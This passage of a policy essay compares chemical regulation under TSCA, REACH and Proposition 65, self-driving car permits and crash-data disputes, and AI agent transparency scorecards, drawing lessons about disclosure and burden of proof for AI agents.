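For most of the twentieth century, companies could sell solvents, dyes and flame retardants without testing whether they caused cancer or birth defects. The United States and the European Union have since put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Under the American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needs evidence about a chemical before restricting it. Under the EU's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, a company needs to file data about a chemical before selling it. Both laws cover many of the same substances, so comparing them is useful for seeing how each default affects testing.

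### Evidence of risk before tests for risk

TSCA originally let the EPA order tests on a chemical already in use only if it found that existing data were insufficient and testing was necessary. The agency also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made large quantities of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, calls the risk finding a Catch-22, because the agency needed signs of danger to order the tests that would reveal danger. The EPA could avoid this problem by using the exposure finding instead, but it still had to issue a formal rule.

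Stephenson (2009), in *Chemical Regulation*, described the results to Congress for its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The EPA took two to ten years to complete a testing rule. It had required tests for only about 200 chemicals, although about 62,000 were already on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. Companies had to give 90 days' notice before making a new chemical and hand over any test data they had, but they didn't have to run any tests. About 85% of the notices contained no health or safety test data.

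The 62,000 older chemicals were grandfathered, so they could stay on the market without prior review. Before REACH, Europe similarly required tests for substances introduced after 1981 but not for the roughly 100,000 already in use. Such an exemption protects old products from competition with newer ones that may be safer. A rule that exempted AI agents already running would do the same.

To ban a chemical, the EPA had to prove much more than that the chemical was dangerous. It started work on asbestos in 1979, reviewed over a hundred studies, and banned most asbestos products in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether future benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450–800 million, or between $2.2 million and $5.4 million per life. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

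The judges accepted that asbestos is toxic but objected that the agency lacked "substantial evidence" for the rule, a stricter requirement than courts usually apply to regulations. The EPA had also revealed one of its methods for estimating exposure only after the hearings. And TSCA required the least burdensome effective measure, whereas the agency had mostly compared a ban with doing nothing. Some of these objections were reasonable. The cost per life saved differed greatly between products, which the average didn't show, and the agency had defended spending $23.7 million on one ban to save less than a third of a life. But the ruling meant that the EPA had to supply evidence on alternatives and costs for each use of a chemical already known to be deadly. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered TSCA a dead letter after this, and the agency didn't complete another ban or limit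 under the same section for decades.

The best evidence that these defaults affected testing is a 1984 National Research Council study, which *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) uses to argue against them. The council estimated that 76–82% of ordinary commercial chemicals had no toxicity data, depending on production volume. The figure was 38% for pesticides and their inert ingredients, and 25% for drugs and the substances mixed into them. Companies generally needed approval to sell pesticides and drugs, but they also had other reasons to test them, because those products are meant to affect living things. Still, chemicals sold in the largest volumes were no better tested than the rest, so exposure alone evidently didn't persuade companies to test.

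### The 2016 reform

Congress amended TSCA in June 2016, the first major reform since 1976 according to the American Chemistry Council's *Third Anniversary of the 2016 Amendments to TSCA* (2019). If the EPA needs data to review a chemical, it can now order tests without first finding a risk. It must review existing chemicals in order of priority, and it does not consider costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. Congress also dropped the "least burdensome" requirement.

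For new chemicals, the reform changed the default much as the 1962 drug law had for drugs. Previously, a company could start production if the EPA did nothing for 90 days. Now it has to wait for the agency's decision, and the agency must restrict any chemical it has too little information to judge. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a GAO report, found that the agency met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022.

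For existing chemicals, the burden of persuasion stayed with the EPA. In 2024, 33 years after losing in court, the agency used its new powers to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos. That year it also restricted methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. But on September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the methylene chloride rule and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, Engler and Schmit, 2026) reports that the court again held the EPA to the substantial-evidence standard and criticised the agency for dismissing information without good reason. The EPA can now get data more easily than in 1991, but it can still lose if the court finds its interpretation of the data unconvincing.

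Congress may change TSCA again. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reported in August that more than 30 scientists and health advocates had urged senators not to weaken the law. After the November elections, Aidala and Hansen wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) that the outgoing Congress might renew the fees companies pay under TSCA but probably wouldn't change much else.

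### No data, no market

REACH requires companies to register any substance they make in or import into the EU in quantities of at least one tonne a year, with some exemptions. The regulation's own heading for this rule is "No data, no market". A registration is a dossier on the substance's properties, uses and hazards. How much a company must supply depends on its tonnage:

| Tonnes a year, per company | Examples of what the dossier must contain |
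|---|---|
| 1–10 | Physical properties and basic toxicity tests, with lighter duties for some older substances |
| 10–100 | Also a 28-day toxicity study and a chemical safety report |
| 100–1,000 | Also a 90-day study and a study of harm to the developing fetus |
| 1,000 or more | Also further studies of reproduction and development |

Companies that sell the same substance are supposed to share data and register jointly. They can sometimes skip a test by arguing that a similar substance has already been tested. They also need permission from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before running many of the larger animal studies, which keeps them from repeating those studies unnecessarily.

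GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007) contrasts TSCA with REACH's principle that companies are responsible for showing that their chemicals do no harm. In practice, REACH mainly shifts the burden of production. A company must file evidence, but a regulator that wants to restrict an ordinary registered substance must still show that it poses an unacceptable risk. The burden of persuasion moves to companies for a short list of substances of very high concern. To keep using one of these, a company must show either that it can adequately control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative.

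By the last major deadline in 2018, 13,620 companies had registered 21,551 substances. The EPA obtained far less information by ordering tests, although American companies also gave it data voluntarily. But many of the European dossiers were poor. German federal authorities screened dossiers for about 1,800 high-volume substances and reported in 2018 that roughly a third lacked required information. They couldn't settle many other cases without a closer review. That year ECHA examined 286 dossiers in depth and found that about three-quarters needed more data. ECHA picks many dossiers because it suspects a problem, so this share is higher than it would be across all dossiers.

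The gaps arose partly because companies could get a registration number without anyone judging their science. ECHA's software checked whether they had filled in the required fields, and its staff only began checking some entries by hand in 2016. Despite the rule of "no data, no market", a company could also keep selling a substance while ECHA reviewed its dossier, asked for missing studies and waited for the results, which could take years.

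The EU responded by raising the minimum share of dossiers ECHA must check in each tonnage band from 5% to 20%, and by the end of 2023 the agency had checked about 21% of full registrations. The duty to file produced data, but getting adequate data also took inspectors and repeated demands. An AI regulator that accepted safety reports from developers would need staff who could evaluate them and the power to stop sales when a report was inadequate.

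The European Commission's reviews estimated that the early registration deadlines cost industry more than €2 billion. The Commission found mixed effects on innovation, with some companies developing substitutes for hazardous substances and others moving research staff onto compliance. Small firms found the costs hardest to bear. REACH also removed a barrier to innovation by making companies register old substances as well as new ones. The Commission has repeatedly delayed a planned revision of the law. In September 2025 its internal review board rejected the supporting impact assessment, and the Commission had made no proposal by the end of the year.

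### Why a company might prefer not to know

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to test because the result might have to be disclosed or acted on. Wagner argues that American injury law encouraged it. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to produce research showing that the chemical can cause the disease. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it does none, the victim usually can't sue successfully. If it does the research and finds a danger, it creates evidence against itself. A cancer study also cost $2–4 million in the 1990s, and buyers rarely rewarded testing because they assumed products were safe.

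Some of the uncertainty is unavoidable. Wagner distinguishes questions that science can't answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. To be 95% confident that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to dose three million animals and compare them with three million others. But one or two laboratory tests are enough for a basic screening, and companies had often not done even those. In a later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024), Wagner adds that companies can also avoid liability by controlling the research that does get done.

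Requiring companies to disclose what they know can discourage them from testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, show that sellers will test and disclose unless disclosure is compulsory. Suppose that testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, a seller loses nothing by testing, since it can keep a bad result to itself. Buyers know this and take silence as bad news, so sellers disclose their results. If disclosure is compulsory, a silent seller can credibly say that it hasn't tested, because the law would have made it reveal any result. Buyers then treat its product as average, and the seller avoids the risk of finding out that it is worse.

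A hypothetical market of 100 companies, each selling a different solvent, shows how the rules compare when tests are costly. Eighty of the solvents are safe and 20 are harmful, but nobody knows which. A solvent that buyers know to be safe earns $50 million, and one they know to be harmful earns nothing. Profit rises in proportion to the probability that a solvent is safe, so an average untested one earns $40 million. A reliable test costs $2 million, and half the companies can't afford it.

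If disclosure is voluntary, the 50 companies that can afford the test run it. Forty get good results and publish them, and ten get bad results and say nothing. Buyers can't distinguish those ten from the 50 that never tested. Of the 60 silent companies, 20 have harmful solvents, so buyers think each solvent has a two-thirds chance of being safe, and each company earns $33.3 million. A company that tests makes 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 33.3 − 2, or $44.7 million on average, more than the $33.3 million it would make without testing.

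If disclosure is compulsory, testing earns an expected 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 − 2, or $38 million. Not testing earns $40 million, so no company tests. A third rule, similar to REACH, requires disclosure and bans the sale of untested solvents. A company that doesn't test then earns nothing, so every company that can afford the test runs it.

| Rule | Average profit from testing | Profit from not testing | Harmful solvents on sale | Safe solvents kept off sale |
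|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | $44.7 million | $33.3 million | 20 | 0 |
| Compulsory disclosure | $38 million | $40 million | 20 | 0 |
| Compulsory disclosure and no sale without a test | $38 million | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Compulsory disclosure on its own is the worst of the three here. It leaves as many harmful solvents on sale as voluntary disclosure does, and buyers no longer know which 40 are safe. The ban on untested products removes the harmful ones, but also 40 safe ones whose makers couldn't afford a test. If companies that sell the same substance can share the cost of a test, as under REACH, the ban removes fewer safe ones.

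Economists disagree about how much testing is desirable. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) finds that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on acquiring information, and favours compulsory disclosure for sellers. A seller may pay for a test in the hope of a higher price, even if the result doesn't help anyone use the product better. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell 2010), the information helps buyers decide whether to buy, and companies usually can't capture its full value. More testing is then worth having, so voluntary disclosure can be the better rule even though it lets companies hide bad results. Too much testing is unlikely to be the main concern for chemicals with no toxicity data.

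Polinsky and Shavell find that the choice of disclosure rule doesn't matter under strict liability, where companies must pay for all the harm they cause even if they weren't careless, because buyers expect compensation and don't need to know the risk. But this assumes that victims can prove what harmed them. The victims Wagner describes can't when nobody has tested the chemical, so strict liability doesn't solve the problem unless courts also change who has to prove causation.

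Enforcement involves a similar trade-off. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from looking for information. A regulator that can require the tests avoids this trade-off, and Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate.

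In the models so far, a company either runs a test or doesn't. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies someone who can investigate secretly, for free and in as much depth as they like. To apply this to a product, suppose it has a one-in-four chance of being safe. The company can say nothing, or show a certificate available to anyone whose research puts the probability of safety at 50% or more. Customers buy nothing if they put that probability below 40%, place an order worth 1 if they put it at 40% or more but below 80%, and place an order worth 3 if they put it at 80% or more.

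If customers could watch the research, the company would design it to end at either 0% or 80%. The 80% result would come up 31% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.94. If the research is secret, the company could do weaker research that ends at 70% and show the same certificate more often. Customers foresee this and treat the certificate as proof of only 50%. The company therefore does just enough research to reach 50%, and its average payoff falls to 0.5. If a second certificate requiring 90% is also available, the average payoff rises to 0.83. A company with good prospects can thus benefit from a stricter standard, because customers believe the stricter certificate.

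Secret, nearly free tests are realistic for software but not for chemicals. If a purchasing agent's developer reports only that the agent met some minimum safety score, the company using it should assume that the agent barely met it. Escudé also finds that once people know someone could prove good news, they stop taking that person's claim of ignorance at face value. A large AI developer that says it never checked whether its agent pays forged invoices deserves less benefit of the doubt than a chemical company in 1980 that said it had never run a two-year cancer study.

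### When companies know and don't tell

TSCA imposed only a weak duty to test, but it strictly required companies to tell the EPA about any information they obtained that suggested a substantial risk. Companies could have legally avoided reporting by choosing not to test, but some did the studies and withheld the results from the EPA.

The best-documented cases involve PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick and waterproof products. *The Devil They Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examined industry documents from 1961 to 2006 and found that companies knew by 1970 that one of these chemicals was highly toxic when inhaled. According to the EPA, DuPont learned in 1981 that the PFAS chemical PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The company also found PFOA in drinking water near its West Virginia plant. The EPA learned of this in 2001 from Robert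 Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company files while suing DuPont on behalf of a farmer.

DuPont settled with the EPA in 2005 for $16.5 million, roughly five hours of its sales that year, without admitting liability. The settlement included $6.25 million for environmental projects and a $10.25 million fine, which the agency called its largest under any environmental law at the time. In 2006, 3M paid about $1.5 million, or about 35 minutes of sales, over 244 alleged TSCA violations that it had disclosed in an audit, including late reports on PFAS. Fines this small are unlikely to deter a company from withholding results that threaten a major product.

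Lawsuits cost the companies far more, but only after someone had produced the missing evidence, decades after the companies' own studies. In 2005 DuPont settled a class action by residents near the plant and agreed to fund an independent panel of three epidemiologists. A linked health project collected data from about 69,000 people. The panel found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. For residents with any of these conditions, DuPont had agreed not to dispute that PFOA could cause it. In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours paid $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over PFAS contamination.

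Congress has since told the EPA to collect what companies know about PFAS, but even a duty to hand over existing data can fail if the government keeps postponing the deadline. *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* (Bergeson, Hutton and Schmit, 2026) describes how little has come of this effort. The 2023 rule required anyone who had made or imported PFAS since 2011 to report its uses, volumes and health effects, at an expected cost to companies of nearly $1 billion. Reporting was supposed to start in November 2024, but the Biden and Trump administrations both postponed it. In November 2025 the EPA proposed exempting imported articles, by-products and several other categories. In August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to prevent another delay, according to *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline* (Borst, 2026).

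### California's warning law

California voters took another approach in 1986 with Proposition 65. The state keeps a list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm, and a business with at least ten employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to one, unless the exposure is low enough. For a chemical that causes cancer, this usually means no more than one extra case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. For reproductive harm, the exposure must be at least 1,000 times lower than a level with no observable effect. If someone sues over a missing warning, the business has the burden of proving that the exposure was low enough. Private citizens can bring these cases, and penalties can reach $2,500 per violation per day.

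California also publishes "safe harbour" levels, below which a business doesn't need to warn. David Roe, an environmental lawyer who helped write Proposition 65, argued that the law reversed industry's attitude to official thresholds. Under TSCA, a company benefits from scientific uncertainty because the EPA has to resolve it before acting. Under Proposition 65, the company has to resolve it in court, chemical by chemical, unless the state has set a level, so it wants the state to set one quickly. California has published levels for more than 300 chemicals, which is consistent with Roe's claim, although the state might have set many of them anyway.

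Proposition 65 doesn't ban anything, however, and a business can avoid the burden of proof by putting up a warning. Many do so without measuring the exposure, because a sign costs less than a study or a lawsuit. Customers therefore learn little about which products are dangerous. Companies have a reason to test mainly when a warning would hurt sales.

Coffee sellers had such a reason, since roasting creates acrylamide, a listed chemical. Starbucks and other companies fought a lawsuit over the missing warnings for years, and in 2018 a judge ruled that they hadn't proved their case for an exemption. The state did its own review of the research on coffee and cancer, and in 2019 it exempted coffee from the warning.

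## Self-driving cars: permits, crash data and withheld evidence

A self-driving car is an AI agent that already works among the public. When it hits someone, there are usually witnesses, so its maker can't easily avoid learning about the harm the way a chemical company could by never running a cancer study. But the maker holds the car's record of the crash, including the video and what the software detected. Regulators and injured people may need that record to work out what went wrong.

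### Permits and self-certification

In California, a company needs separate permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can test self-driving cars with a safety driver, test them without a driver, or offer them to the public. To charge passengers, it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. The company must describe its testing and certify that the cars can handle the roads they will use, but the rules don't set a maximum crash rate. The DMV can suspend a permit if it decides that the cars are unsafe or that the company misrepresented their safety.

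Federal law, by contrast, lets carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, without waiting for approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The standards cover features such as brakes and airbags, but not how well software drives. To force a recall, the agency has to show that a vehicle has a safety defect. In January 2026, for example, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school and caused minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day. NHTSA (2026) then opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 3,067 vehicles, but this step doesn't take any cars off the road.

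Britain chose a system closer to California's. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and the safety principles behind that decision must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The act also makes it a crime for the company responsible for the car to withhold safety information. The Law Commissions, whose proposals led to the act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Waymo already prepares safety cases for its own releases. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

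### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her too. According to Cruise, the car's software misclassified this as a side collision, so the car pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously hurt.

Cruise met state and federal officials the next day. A poor internet connection kept the officials from seeing all of Cruise's 45-second video, which included the dragging, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). The Cruise employees in these meetings knew about the dragging and didn't mention it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. Smith (2024), a law professor, notes that the company did mention it in a 30-day report.

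On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a safety driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said the footage it first saw ended before the dragging, and that it learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had intended to deceive anyone. The firm was investigating its own clients, and Smith points out that its report barely discusses GM's role.

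Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned. The fines it agreed to pay in 2024 were small: $112,500 to the state utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. That December, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension probably wasn't the only reason. But Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and it spent its last year rebuilding trust while Waymo added passengers.

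### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

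Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla and spent years trying to get the car's record of the crash. Tesla told them it didn't have the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent the data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and marked its local copy for deletion. The plaintiffs obtained a forensic copy of the car's Autopilot computer, and a hacker they had hired recovered the data from it. Tesla then found its own copy. Its lawyers told the jury that the company had been clumsy but hadn't hidden anything on purpose.

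In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the award as $42.6 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages. It is unclear how much of the punitive award was for the missing data, because the jurors also heard how Tesla marketed Autopilot. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla has appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case tracker, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the case as pending.

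### What withholding costs

Cruise lost its permits 22 days after the crash. The DMV didn't have to wait for a trial or prove what had caused the woman's injuries. The verdict against Tesla took more than six years, during which the company kept selling cars with Autopilot, and the $243 million it was ordered to pay equals about 22 hours of its 2024 revenue. The verdict also depended on the plaintiffs having the money and skill to recover a deleted file.

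A rough calculation shows how the two systems affect a company's decision whether to hide evidence. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. Suppose another company would have to settle for $60 million if it handed over its crash data, but would pay nothing if it hid the data successfully and $243 million if it was caught. Hiding the data would save money on average only if the chance of discovery was below 60/243, or about 25%. If the company would instead lose a permit for a $10 billion business when caught, hiding the data would save money only if that chance was below 0.6%.

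This assumes that the company keeps its permit if it tells the truth. If an honest report would also cause it to lose the permit, the company has nothing more to lose by hiding the crash. Figueroa and colleagues found the same problem with fines that take away all of a company's profit. Waymo reported its collision with the child immediately and kept its cars on the road. That crash was much less serious than Cruise's, so the comparison is loose, but regulators who want prompt reports should probably penalize concealment much more harshly than the crash itself.

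In a lawsuit, judges can punish a company more directly for withholding evidence, if they are willing. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* describes another Florida family's request that the court end the case in their favour because, they say, Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests.

### How many miles prove a car safe

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To find the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn is about 3, and the 95% upper bound is

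p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule behind the earlier example of 3,000 clean invoices and an error rate below one in 1,000. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes were killing 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

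That assumes no one dies. If one person does, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which doesn't need the approximation.

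Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the 3/n rule requires only about 3.9 million injury-free miles. Companies can also test their software in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these simulations only cover situations that human drivers got into, so they can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

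The assumption that every mile is alike is also doubtful. Waymo's cars share software, so one bad update can affect thousands of them on the same day. Each update also makes the earlier miles somewhat less relevant. If a regulator restarted the count after every update, it would never reach 275 million miles, but without any restarts, new software would get credit for the old software's record.

### Waymo's record

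By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. The miles weren't death-free, however. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo wasn't to blame, but comparisons of this kind count crashes regardless of fault. The company says it still has too few miles to compare deaths on their own. For less extreme outcomes, the difference is large:

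| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

In the last row, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts its own crashes from its reports to the federal government and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

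It helps that outsiders have checked Waymo's crash record. For *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco and no lower in Austin, though it had driven little in Austin. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from a later period and concluded that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them.

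Some of Waymo's advantage in injuries comes from empty cars. Nearly half of the Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody inside, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that nearly half of the company's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. This can't account for the airbag figures, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. A bigger issue is that the comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo would meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver.

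*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) argued that the question was open and that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Zipper is right that nobody knows the answer for deaths, or for companies other than Waymo. For injuries, though, there is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the city streets where the company operates.

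### Crash reports without mileage

Much of this evidence exists because of a 2021 NHTSA order. It requires companies to report crashes on public roads if a driverless system, or a driver-assistance system such as Autopilot, was on within 30 seconds of the impact. At first, operators of driverless cars had to report any physical contact, however slight, which is why 78% of the crashes Teoh and colleagues read were, in their judgment, too minor for a reasonable person to report.

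NHTSA narrowed the order in June 2025. It set property damage thresholds for reporting, close to those for police reports, and gave companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. It also dropped the zip code from the form, then restored it in September. The thresholds are reasonable because they mostly remove trivial incidents, but they mean that a fall in reports after June 2025 isn't evidence that the cars got safer. Losing the zip codes mattered more, because crash rates vary a lot between neighbourhoods. Waymo's published crash data have the same gap.

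The reports can alert NHTSA to possible defects, which is their intended purpose. They are much worse for comparing companies, because the order doesn't require anyone to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues' sample included 488 crashes from Waymo, 141 from Cruise and 53 from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Without mileage, nobody can tell which had the lowest crash rate. Companies can also redact their crash descriptions, and some redacted them completely. Reports often come in duplicate, so the researchers had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents before starting their analysis.

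Only Waymo publishes detailed mileage. The developer in the purchasing example could say it had never tested its agent, but a robotaxi company can't plausibly say it doesn't know how far its cars have driven, so its silence is stronger evidence of a poor record. But a small company may have driven too little to show anything, or may want to hide its plans from competitors. Requiring companies to report mileage would settle this with little extra work, and Teoh and colleagues recommend it. California's utilities commission already collects mileage from the companies it lets carry passengers, and Hubbard's figure for empty miles comes from that data.

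### Permission in stages

If regulators had required 275 million miles without a death before launch, Waymo still wouldn't be carrying passengers, six years after it opened its service to the public in Phoenix. The best evidence that its cars are safe comes from letting them drive, which exposes other people on the road to the risk before anyone knows how large it is. *The Enemy of Good*, a later RAND report, estimates that deploying driverless cars when they are at least slightly safer than people would save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Test drives before launch can't establish that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

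Staged permission is a way around the problem. The regulator allows a small deployment, looks at the results, and then decides whether to allow a larger one. Waymo grew roughly this way, from 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million there in 2024. Kalra and Paddock had called for rules that similarly adapt as evidence comes in.

The 3/n rule gives a rough guide to how large the next stage should be. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so another m trials should produce no more than about 3m/n failures on average. If the purchasing agent has made 3,000 correct payments, the next 3,000 should include at most about three wrong ones. With a cap of $500 per payment, those three would cost the company up to $1,500. Without the cap, three wrong payments of $100,000 could cost it $300,000. The company could raise the cap gradually, as long as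 the agent stays much the same and thieves don't change their methods.

With cars, the early stages can measure only minor crashes and injuries, and the regulator has to hope that deaths will follow the same pattern, which they may not. After a Cruise car hit someone, its software pulled over with the person still under the car. A human driver would rarely do this, and no count of minor collisions would have predicted it. Companies also need new evidence of safety when their cars start using new kinds of roads. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, and Phil and Jun describe in *Weekly News* how the company restricted its freeway driving and then recalled its software.

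The regulator also needs to be able to move a company back a stage without shutting down its whole business. In August 2023, a week after California allowed Cruise to charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed. Under federal law, NHTSA would have had to negotiate a recall or prove a defect.

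## Safety scorecards that count silence against the developer

California could suspend Cruise's permits when it learned what the company had left out. Most AI agents don't need a permit, so regulators usually have nothing to suspend. Researchers and campaigners have instead started publishing scorecards, which show what each developer has disclosed and generally give no credit for what it hasn't. Scorecards can't force developers to disclose anything, so they work only if buyers, investors or legislators hold the gaps against the developer.

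### Three scorecards

The AI Agent Index is the one that deals specifically with agents. Its latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and HubSpot's business agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields about each agent from public documents and invited the developers to correct the entries, but they didn't add up a score. They wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that something doesn't exist.

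Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of their 240 entries are blank. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 had no information about outside testing. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself. The others had at most a document about the underlying model, which gives little information about what happens once someone gives the model tools, a memory and permission to act. Agents that automate business tasks, such as the purchasing agent, had the highest share of blanks, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat-based agents.

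It is unclear whether agent developers are becoming more open. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found ample information about what agents could do and little about their safety. The second edition covers fewer agents in more depth and uses different fields, so comparing the two editions' totals wouldn't reveal much about developers' conduct.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates the developers of the general-purpose models that most agents run on. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point for an adequate disclosure and nothing for silence. Since 2025, a developer can also earn a point by saying that it doesn't have the information and naming the party that does, such as a cloud company that knows how much electricity the training used. The index has had three editions up to 2025, starting with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023)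 and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024):

| Edition | Companies or groups rated | Average score | Who compiled the answers | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers | The original 100 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | The developers | The same 100 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 55 new, 36 altered, 9 unchanged |

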